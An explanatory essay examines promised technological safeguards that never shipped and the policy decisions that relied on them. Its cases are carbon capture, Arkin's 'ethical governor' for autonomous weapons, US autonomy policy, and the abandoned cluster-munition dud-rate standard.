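# Promised Safeguards That Never Shipped, and the Policy Decisions That Relied on Them

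## What a promised safeguard is and how decisions come to rest on one

Governments and companies have often defended a risky technology by pointing to a safeguard that did not yet work. From the 1990s, for example, researchers proposed capturing carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power stations and storing it underground. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) promised to cut a plant's emissions by up to 90 per cent. Developers could then present a new plant as "CCS-ready", with the capture equipment to come later. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, treat CCS as one of a series of promises that allowed governments to put off cutting emissions. They write that CCS-readiness even helped the construction of new fossil-fuel plants to continue, while CCS itself got little further than research facilities.

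### Terms

The capture equipment was a promised safeguard, meaning a protective device, software function or procedure that does not yet work in service but that someone offers as a reason for a decision. Decision-makers rely on a promised safeguard when they use it as a reason to permit, fund or buy something, or to refrain from regulating it. A safeguard has shipped once it works in ordinary service at the promised specification, so a prototype, simulation or announcement does not count.

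A commitment has a specification, a date, a test, and a consequence that the promiser cannot cancel alone. An aspiration is a stated aim that lacks at least one of these. The standard is deliberately strict, so a sincere plan that a company announces with a figure and a year is still an aspiration if the company can drop it without penalty. CCS-readiness falls well short of a commitment, since leaving space beside a chimney for carbon capture equipment sets neither a deadline for installing it nor a penalty for never doing so.

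An acceptance test settles whether a safeguard does what the promiser said it would, by measuring it against a number that both sides agreed on in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who recommended an upper bound on the risk from nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. One can check a reactor design against a figure like that. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has agreed on comparable thresholds for AI, and that developers fill the gap with safety claims that outsiders cannot verify.

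A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company or industry that no law obliges it to keep. Despite the name, it is usually an aspiration in the sense above, though companies sometimes keep such pledges, as carmakers did with automatic braking. A conditional approval is a permission that lapses, or that the regulator can withdraw, if a promised safeguard or study does not arrive.

The word "promise" can mean an obligation or only potential, as in "a promising student". Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, examined a Twitter exchange about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The technology scholar Jack Stilgoe had attributed to the researcher David Keith a promise that geoengineering would be "cheap and technically easy". Keith replied that he was not sure what kind of promise Stilgoe thought he was making, and the writer Oliver Morton objected that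 the word implies a moral lapse if the statement proves false. Nerlich attributes the confusion to ordinary speakers mostly using the word for an obligation, while scholars of technology use it for potential. A legislator at a hearing can likewise mistake a developer's description of potential for an obligation. Even a sincerely accepted obligation may have no deadline and no test for whether it has been met.

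### How a safeguard fails to ship

Developers may never build the safeguard, or may build only a prototype, as happened for years with CCS. They may finish the device but the owner or operator may leave it switched off, in which case the equipment list is accurate but the safeguard protects nobody. The safeguard may arrive after the decision it supported has already had its effect. It may also fall short of the promised specification, for example by having a higher error rate or by being an optional extra instead of standard equipment.

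These failures need different evidence. The day after a deadline, a late safeguard looks the same as one that will never ship. A safeguard weaker than the one promised is easy to miss because something did ship, and the shortfall is visible only by comparison with the promise's original wording. Identifying a safeguard that the operator has switched off requires records of use, because engineering records don't show whether it is running.

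A safeguard can also ship without solving the problem. McLaren and Markusson note that switching from coal to gas helped some countries reduce the emissions intensity of their energy, but that globally, gas plants have tended to add to existing capacity instead of replacing it. Whoever promised a safeguard may have taken responsibility only for delivering it, not for whether it solved the problem.

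### Evidence that anyone relied on it

It is usually easier to show that a safeguard was late than to show that anybody relied on it. The best evidence of reliance is a decision document, such as a permit or a minister's published reasons, in which the decision-makers cite the safeguard. The evidence is weaker if lobbyists, officials or legislators cited the safeguard while arguing for the outcome that followed, but the deciding body never stated what persuaded it. The weakest evidence is inference, where the promise came before the decision and would have made it easier, but no document connects the two.

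Even if the decision document cites a safeguard, the safeguard may not have caused the decision. Officials tend to give the reasons that will stand up best in public or in court, and a minister who has already resolved to approve a power station has good reason to mention the capture equipment. The safeguard caused the decision only if the decision would have gone the other way without it. Documents seldom show this, though the timing can help. A safeguard first raised after the decision cannot have caused it, while a refusal that officials reverse once the safeguard is promised suggests that the promise influenced them. A decision-maker who depended on the safeguard also has reason to reopen the matter when it fails to come, although inertia can keep a decision in place too. Claiming that a safeguard caused a decision therefore takes more evidence than claiming reliance, which, as defined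 above, requires only that the decision-maker used the safeguard as a reason.

### How promises turn into requirements

An unbuilt device is appealing partly because it lets people avoid a fight over behaviour. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, started from the observation that solving a social problem means persuading many people to act differently, which is slow and often fails. A technological fix avoids this difficulty. If people insist on driving drunk, engineers can build cars that prevent injury in a crash, and if people want more water, engineers can use nuclear reactors to desalt seawater.

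Weinberg conceded that technological solutions were incomplete, were liable to replace one social problem with another, and would never replace social engineering, but he argued that they could "buy time". That defence assumes that the fix arrives. Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge desalting plants would be built on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He gave a timeframe but no number of plants and no test for whether the forecast had come true, and nobody would be held responsible if the plants were not built. He also ran one of the laboratories that he was urging the government to use for such problems, so he had an interest in being believed.

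In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied how statements of this kind gain influence. He followed expectations at three levels: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements at all three levels. People use a statement about a future technology to direct money and effort and to justify what they are doing, rather than treating it as a forecast to check later.

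Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the cycle. Someone offers a vague picture of what a technology could do. Others work out which specific functions the technology would need, and these become requirements. The requirements then define a protected space, with funding and a research project, where people try to meet them. After several rounds, the gap between promise and technology may narrow. Borup and Konrad contrast this with consumer goods, where the gap between what the seller promises and what the buyer gets is usually small. A legislator who accepts a promised safeguard has no finished product to inspect.

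*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, including van Lente, 2006) helped make this a field of study. The field's main idea is that expectations are "performative", meaning that voicing them changes what other people do. According to a founding passage that Nerlich quotes, expectations attract necessary allies, including regulators, and help build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

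Those obligations can fall on people who promised nothing. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, quotes a US under-secretary of commerce who in 2004 listed what nanotechnology might do, from feeding the hungry to making the blind see, and concluded that trying to halt it would be "unethical". In France, opponents of genetically modified crops were accused of keeping a treatment from children with cystic fibrosis because they objected to maize that produced a medical enzyme. It later emerged that there were alternatives to the modified plants. Both cases concern promised benefits. A promised safeguard also answers the objection itself, so anyone who still wants a restriction appears to be guarding against a danger that engineers are about to remove. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, sees this in military AI, where advocates dismiss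 known risks by citing capabilities they expect systems to develop, and so justify deploying risky systems now.

The promiser may face no consequences when the promise fails. Joly criticises the "hype cycle", a chart from the consultancy Gartner on which every new technology passes through inflated expectations and then disillusionment. If disappointment is a natural stage, nobody has to account for it. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, adds that promisers blame failure on too little money or too much legislation, which amounts to asking for more money and less legislation.

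McLaren and Markusson's history of climate policy applies this kind of analysis to successive promises over three decades. They divide the period into five phases, each with its own form of target. The last column gives their judgement as of 2020.

| Phase | Form of the target | Main promises | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forest sinks | One more nuclear plant in the UK; sinks perhaps in reverse |
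| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, fuel switching, CCS | Efficiency and switching far short of the promise; CCS barely past research |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | CCS on fossil fuels; CCS on plants that burn biomass | Negligible |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total carbon budget | Removal of carbon dioxide from the air, mainly by biomass with CCS | Mostly imaginary |
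| Paris, 2015 | A limit on warming | More kinds of removal, such as direct air capture | Unproven |

Policymakers came to rely on carbon removal in large part through computer models. These models search for the cheapest route to a climate target, and they discount the future, so a cost in 2070 counts for less than the same cost today. Once modellers included carbon removal, the cheapest route had smaller emissions cuts now and large removals later. Emissions kept rising, and before long the models could hardly reach the target without removals. Removals had begun as a way to save money and had become unavoidable, which is an example of van Lente's conversion of promise into requirement.

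The history is good evidence that the promises came one after another and were poorly kept, but weaker evidence that they caused the delay. The causal claim is an inference, its national examples come mainly from the UK, and governments had other reasons to delay. Emission cuts were costly and unpopular, and President Bush told the Rio summit that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation" some years before enthusiasm for CCS took hold. McLaren and Markusson accept that scientists and modellers may have made the promises in good faith, and that the delaying effect may have become visible only in hindsight.

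### The case for promises

Many of the same scholars think that technology could not do without promises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises supply the momentum many ventures depend on, especially before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying for something nobody has yet shown to be valuable. A new technology also needs standards, suppliers and trained users at about the same time, and the people responsible for each will hold back unless they expect the others to act. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe promises as a way to coordinate the expectations of many parties. Gaillard (2024), in *The rise and fall of promises*, argues that promises make cooperation possible by creating mutual confidence. Some promises help make themselves true by attracting users, because a technology often becomes cheaper and better as more people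 use it.

All this applies to safeguards. If a regulator gave no weight to unbuilt safeguards, firms would have less reason to build them. But the argument supports paying for a safeguard's development much better than it supports permitting the hazard in the meantime. An investor who backs a failed device loses the investment. When a regulator permits a dangerous product because a protective device is expected, and the device never arrives, the loss falls on the people the product injures, who usually had no part in the agreement.

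### Five questions for every case

Weapons, cars, message scanning and AI models have little in common as engineering. The same five questions nevertheless apply to each promise:

1. What was the promise, and who made it?
2. What specification and what date came with it?
3. Who relied on it, and for which decision?
4. What existed at the time of the decision, and what shipped in the end?
5. What followed when the date passed?

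The second question best separates a commitment from an aspiration, but a full test for regulators must also cover who measures the result and who can enforce the consequence. The fifth is the easiest to neglect because, by the time it arises, the decision is old and the officials who made it may have left.

A list of broken promises, however well documented, cannot show how often promises fail unless we also know how many were made, and that total is hard to find. Failures draw lawsuits, inquiries and journalists, while a safeguard that arrives on time soon becomes ordinary equipment, and few people remember that it was promised. Some promises are not yet due, so they count as neither kept nor broken. Gaillard believes that the rate of broken promises in science is high, because research is uncertain and scientists gain in the short term by overpromising, and he has begun work on a way to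 check. His search query finds and dates the predictions in a whole body of texts, then a reader decides which of them were promises and tracks what happened to those. Until someone does the same for safeguards, individual cases can show how a promise came to support a decision and the consequences when it failed, but not how likely the next promise is to fail.

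## Autonomous weapons: the "ethical governor" and the case against a ban

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The main legal objection is that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks on military targets that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military gain. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed to meet this objection with software called an "ethical governor". It would check a robot's decision to attack before the robot could fire, and block any attack that broke the rules. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

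Arkin argued that robots, though imperfect, might eventually behave better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. He cited a US Army survey in which some troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. A robot can also hold its fire for longer than a soldier can, since it has no life to protect. If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But protecting civilians is a reason to build autonomous weapons only if the governor works, and is otherwise a reason to ban them.

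### How the governor works

Arkin and two colleagues, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had a prototype by 2009. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. The robot's main software, the behavioural controller, proposes actions. If a proposed lethal action belongs to the set of permissible ones, the governor passes it on to the weapons. Otherwise the governor substitutes a "null response", and the robot holds its fire. The check has six steps:

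1. The controller proposes an attack, on a mission for which someone has already authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The robot's perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
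3. The governor compares the assertions with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one must apply, so the robot does not carry out a lawful attack that its orders do not require.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
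6. If the remaining harm is acceptable, it lets the robot fire.

Long-term memory stores prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, and short-term memory stores the rules of engagement for a particular mission. Changing the prohibitions requires two people's permission. Every rule has a flag that marks it as active or inactive, partly so that operators can override it.

In step 5, the software starts with the most effective weapon and considers each release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition, such as by damaging a hospital, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. If even the least harmful option does too much damage, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it does not fire. The limit on damage depends on the target's "military necessity", rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the prototype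 allows no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

### A funeral and a convoy

In one of the team's simulations, an uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside a zone where the aircraft's orders allow it to attack. The team had set the controller to attack any enemy it identified, so there would be an attack for the governor to stop.

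The governor generates four assertions: the target is inside the kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a gathering of troops, and it is near a cultural landmark. One of the stored prohibitions protects cultural property. Its logical form is:

*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. It also reports which rule it applied, so the robot's planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative. Because the attack fails at step 3, the governor never checks for an obligation to fire or estimates the damage.

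In a second simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and the rules of engagement require it. The governor rejects a release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and keeps searching until it finds one that spares both buildings. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows this risk because the convoy's necessity rating permits limited collateral damage.

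### Where the design breaks

The governor's reasoning in both simulations depends on assertions that it cannot check. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination a "major assumption" of the research. They believed that engineers would eventually achieve it despite the confusion of battle, and designed the governor to act on the information once it was available. They had not yet settled on a method for weighing the evidence about a target. But the laws of war are hard to follow in large part because it is hard to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or to notice that a soldier is trying to surrender. If a soldier has surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm has the robot call for friendly forces to take them prisoner, but some other system has to recognise the surrender.

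Missing information can also make the governor less cautious. If the aircraft cannot identify soldiers with enough certainty to meet the threshold, it is not permitted to attack. But if the cemetery is missing from its map and its cameras do not recognise the graves, nothing generates the assertion about a cultural landmark. The second half of the prohibition is then not true, and the attack passes that check. The governor can therefore protect only the hospitals and cemeteries that the robot has mapped or can recognise.

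People also make the most important judgement, which is how many civilian deaths are excessive. International law has no formula for this, so the prototype set the limit using a table and a necessity rating. If a commander rates a target 5 instead of 2, the permitted collateral damage rises from low to high, and the governor enforces the higher limit. Operators can also deactivate rules, which disables part of the safeguard.

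The tests took place in MissionLab, a simulation environment, with invented weapon statistics. A Hellfire, for example, had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, and a guided bomb 90 per cent. The tests showed that the software applied its rules in the right order, but they could not show how often a real aircraft would mistake a wedding for a gathering of troops. A government would need to know that error rate before relying on the governor.

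Arkin's proposal was an aspiration, though an unusually detailed one. It specified the governor's logic but set no maximum error rate for the sensors, no delivery date and no penalty for failure. In 2017 Arkin said battlefield use was perhaps "a decade or two away", or between about 2027 and 2037, so his forecast has not yet failed.

### The governor in the debate over a ban

Campaigners against autonomous weapons were among those who did most to publicise the governor. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic described it in *Losing Humanity* (2012) as one of the main proposals for making autonomous weapons comply with the law. They concluded that even with such mechanisms the weapons would appear unable to meet the law's key requirements, and called for a treaty to ban them.

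In a report to the Human Rights Council the following year, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, acknowledged the argument that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, but doubted that they could make the judgements the law requires. He recommended that countries halt the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework.

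In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman (2013) argued against a ban. They said that automation arrives gradually, so no clear line separates a weapon that assists its operator from one that acts alone, and a ban would be hard to define and harder to enforce. A ban would also give up any chance that machines might reduce civilian deaths. They argued that nobody could know in advance that the programming problem was insoluble, though they did not claim that anyone had solved it. They added that existing law already forbids using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

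That last point is Anderson and Waxman's best answer to the charge that they relied on an unbuilt safeguard. If military lawyers review each new weapon and reject those that fail, leaving the option open does no harm. But the state that wants the weapon also carries out the review, usually in secret. Anderson and Waxman's argument about lost lives is also persuasive only if the technology has a reasonable chance of working, and their evidence for that was little more than roboticists' expectations.

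Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who campaigned for a ban, objected that the governor was the back end of a system that depended on sensing technology others had yet to develop. William Fleischman also opposed the weapons in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), which examines the governor in terms of software engineering, law and ethics. A test of the governor could in principle settle Sharkey's objection, but some opponents would object even to a perfect governor because they believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

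Arkin opposed a ban but supported a moratorium until researchers could show that the robots complied with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Under this policy, civilians would not be put at risk if the safeguard never arrived. However, Arkin did not quantify the human performance that the robots had to match, so a government eager to deploy them could choose a comparison that favored them.

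### The US working paper of 2018

The debate moved to Geneva, where countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before a meeting of experts in April 2018, the United States submitted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). The paper does not mention Arkin or the ethical governor, but makes the broader claim that more automation in weapons can reduce civilian casualties. It supports this with a mixture of weapons that existed, weapons in development and predictions. At the end of the paper, the United States asks other countries to "encourage such innovation" and not to "stigmatize or ban" it.

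| Example in the paper | Status in 2018 | What it does, or might do |
|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Existing | Steers itself by radar after a person launches it |
| C-RAM gun system | Existing | Shoots down incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds |
| CBU-105 bomb | Existing | Releases submunitions that detect tanks and armoured vehicles |
| Small Diameter Bomb II | In development | Finds and classifies targets, and carries a small warhead |
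| DAGR missile | In development | Delivers a 10-pound warhead to within a metre of its target |
| AI analysis of surveillance video | In development | Could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians |
| Better modelling of weapon effects | Forecast | Could predict harm to civilians more accurately |
| "Entirely new capabilities" | Forecast | Could reduce civilian casualties in ways not yet known |

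The existing weapons provide good evidence that precision can spare civilians. In the paper's best-known case, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people chose the bridge as the target, and the US military's policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to laser-guided munitions because it counts them as manually guided. The AMRAAM likewise pursues a target that its operator intends to hit, and C-RAM shoots at projectiles. The CBU-105 comes closest to selecting its own targets, but it searches for armoured vehicles, which are far easier to recognise than a combatant in civilian clothes.

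None of the existing examples shows a machine telling civilians from combatants, so the paper has the same gap as the governor. Where it does address civilians directly, it claims only that AI "could" help commanders notice them and that better software "could" predict the harm to them. These may be reasonable forecasts, but the paper gives no dates or error rates for them. It also devotes a section to devices that make munitions destroy or deactivate themselves, a safeguard with a troubled history in cluster munitions.

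The working paper is strong evidence that the United States used expected technology as a reason not to regulate, since the government published that reason itself. But it is weak evidence that the expectation caused American opposition to a ban, because the United States had military reasons to want the weapons whether or not they spared civilians. It also didn't have to persuade other countries, since the Geneva talks work by consensus and any country can block an agreement.

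### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy relies on human judgement and testing. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which deputy defence secretary Ash Carter first signed on 21 November 2012 (Breaking Defense, 2023), two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to reduce the chance and consequences of failures, including coding errors, enemy cyberattacks and human mistakes, that could lead to "unintended engagements".

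The Department of Defense revised *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in January 2023. The directive requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to verify the hardware and software rigorously. When it announced the revision, the department also said that a weapon must have shown adequate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". That standard is much stricter than a simulation with invented statistics, but it sets no numerical threshold.

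The directive is less restrictive than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander may exercise the necessary judgement when deciding where and when to use a weapon, without approving each attack. A Pentagon official confirmed to reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive much of that review when the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive at any time, so even this directive is not a commitment by the strict standard used here.

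Compliance is uneven too. The 2023 revision requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. Eisner (October 2026) described a study by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely. The projects studied included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

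### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

In early 2026 the Pentagon rejected a much simpler safeguard, a contractual restriction, which requires no new technology and applies as soon as the contract is signed. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He then signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use".

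The courts have split over the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but that an appeals court's ruling for the government still stood in mid-November.

Human Rights Watch also said that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. If so, the directive itself had not changed by June, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described it as establishing the requirement.

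By then, the Pentagon was already under orders to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave it 90 days, until 3 September. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon issued the update, although it may have done so without an announcement.

The memorandum opens with the same hope that the American delegation took to Geneva in 2018, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" if the military adopts it appropriately. Because the memorandum is a presidential order to speed up adoption, it is better evidence of reliance on that hope than a diplomatic paper. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four words, but sets no thresholds for them. It ordered faster adoption before standard methods for testing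 AI systems were in place, and gave officials 120 days to submit them.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. It instructs them to end contracts with uncooperative companies, which Nguyen and Horowitz link to the dispute with Anthropic in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Under the ban on company interference, the military could install and control a future governor, but a supplier could probably not keep the power to block an unlawful attack or to stop an operator from switching the governor off.

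Some in Congress want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association reported that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it alone. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it does not define human judgement. On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

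### What has reached the battlefield

No weapon in service is publicly known to contain an ethical governor of the kind Arkin designed. One could exist, since militaries keep much of their targeting software secret. But a country that had one would have good reason to reveal it at the Geneva talks, where it would be the best available argument against a ban.

Two simpler tools that resemble parts of the governor do exist, but neither has to identify civilians. The American working paper mentions software that planners use to estimate collateral damage, a task similar to step 5 of the governor. It also describes CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles with programmable no-fire zones. A no-fire zone works like one of Arkin's prohibitions, except that it checks only a location, which a person has to enter beforehand.

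In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose seven contractors for a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). They are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. ASIMOV will not itself restrain a weapon, but if it succeeds, it could provide the acceptance test that Arkin's proposal lacked, some fifteen years after the prototype.

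Autonomous weapons are reportedly already in use, although the promised "ethical governor" never shipped. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States is also reorganising its forces for such weapons. In early December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

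Countries meeting in Geneva reached a limited agreement on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them at this meeting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The 2028 deadline falls near the start of the period in which Arkin thought his governor might be ready for battle.

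## Cluster munitions: the one per cent dud rate promised for 2018

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in mid-air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Older types carry from a few dozen to several hundred. Armies value them because one weapon can hit many targets. But some submunitions fail to explode, and these duds can kill people who disturb them years later. The share that fails is called the dud rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites Red Cross estimates that 9 million to 27 million duds remained in Laos after the United States bombed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and that they have since caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

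In 2008 more than 100 countries agreed to ban cluster munitions. The United States instead promised that, after 2018, it would use only those that left less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. This promise was much firmer than anything said about the ethical governor, because it set a failure rate and a deadline and allowed no waivers. The Pentagon abandoned it thirteen months before it was due to take full effect.

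### "Technological fixes" instead of a ban

Frustrated by slow talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Norway and several other countries started separate negotiations in 2007 and agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, and gave members eight years to destroy their stocks. The treaty has no permitted dud rate, but it exempts a few weapons, such as the German SMArt 155 shell, because of their design.

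The United States stayed out of the talks. On 21 May 2008, while delegates were meeting in Dublin, the State Department's Stephen Mull told reporters that a ban would be impossible and called for "technological fixes" to make the weapons harmless once a conflict ended (AFP, *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological fixes'*, 2008). Alvin Weinberg had used the phrase in much the same way, to mean technology that solves a problem without requiring people to change their behaviour. The fixes Mull wanted would let commanders go on fighting as before.

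Robert Gates, the defence secretary, signed the new policy on 19 June. *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (Miles, 2008) reports that when the Pentagon announced it in July, a spokeswoman said officials saw it as a "viable alternative" to a complete ban. American diplomats would also use the policy in negotiations for a different international agreement. The department itself offered the future dud rate as a reason not to accept the treaty, which is unusually direct evidence of reliance.

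However, the safeguard probably did not cause the refusal. The United States had avoided the negotiations from the start, before Gates signed anything. In September 2008 he said that cluster munitions were "an integral part" of American and allied military operations, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2010) records. The promise helped the government defend a position it already held. The Obama administration kept both the position and the policy.

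### What Gates promised

From 2019, American forces were to use only cluster munitions that met the 1 per cent standard. Until then, a combatant commander, a senior officer in charge of a region or function, had to approve any use of the older weapons. The US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable to help diplomats answer British and Australian questions, explained that the ten-year transition would allow time to develop and buy replacements.

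The cable also shows how weak the test was. Each armed service would verify its own weapons, partly by checking the dud rate after using them in the field, and no outside body would see or rule on the results. Losing the older weapons would have been a serious consequence, but the Pentagon would have had to impose it on itself.

There were early reasons to doubt the promise. A 2001 policy had already set the same target, a dud rate below 1 per cent, for submunitions produced from 2005, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. In 2008, Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* reported that congressional researchers questioned whether weapons could reach 99 per cent reliability outside a laboratory.

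### Nine years of replacements

The Pentagon did act on the policy. By August 2017 it had destroyed about 3.7 million cluster munitions containing 406.7 million submunitions, according to a department letter seen by Human Rights Watch. That was more than twice as many submunitions as all the treaty's members combined had destroyed. The Pentagon had also removed a similar number of munitions, which it described as "excess and obsolete", from the active inventory to await disposal.

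Replacing the weapons that commanders still wanted was harder. In December 2008 the Army stopped buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5 per cent of the submunitions were duds. It later spent $1.3 billion on an alternative warhead with no submunitions. The Air Force eventually took the same approach with the BLU-136/B, a bomb that scatters metal fragments instead of bomblets. It did not ask industry for information about the bomb until February 2018. Jennings (2019) reported two contracts for the bomb's casings, worth $600 million each.

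The clearest progress came from giving up submunitions rather than making them reliable. The Army still lacked a full replacement for its artillery stockpile, which the Pentagon had estimated in 2008 to hold more than 80 per cent of American cluster munitions. The Pentagon had allocated $118 million for research and development of replacement technology over fiscal years 2017 to 2021. That schedule ran almost three years past the deadline, which suggests that planners already expected to miss it.

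The United States claimed that one cluster munition, the vehicle-seeking CBU-105, met the standard. Its manufacturer, Textron, announced in August 2016 that it was stopping production, which left the country without a maker of cluster munitions.

### The Shanahan memo

On 30 November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, replaced the Gates policy. He argued that cluster munitions were effective against massed formations, scattered or moving targets, and targets whose exact location was unknown, and that they might do less collateral damage than the single large warheads commanders would otherwise use. He also argued that rivals had developed weapons and tactics since 2008 to keep American forces at a distance. The United States must not lose its "competitive advantage" over them, he wrote, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain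 Cluster Munitions* (2017). Shanahan and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later pointed to a possible war with North Korea. ExecutiveGov reported that Tom Crosson, a Pentagon spokesman, said officials believed a ban would weaken deterrence and leave a gap in capability.

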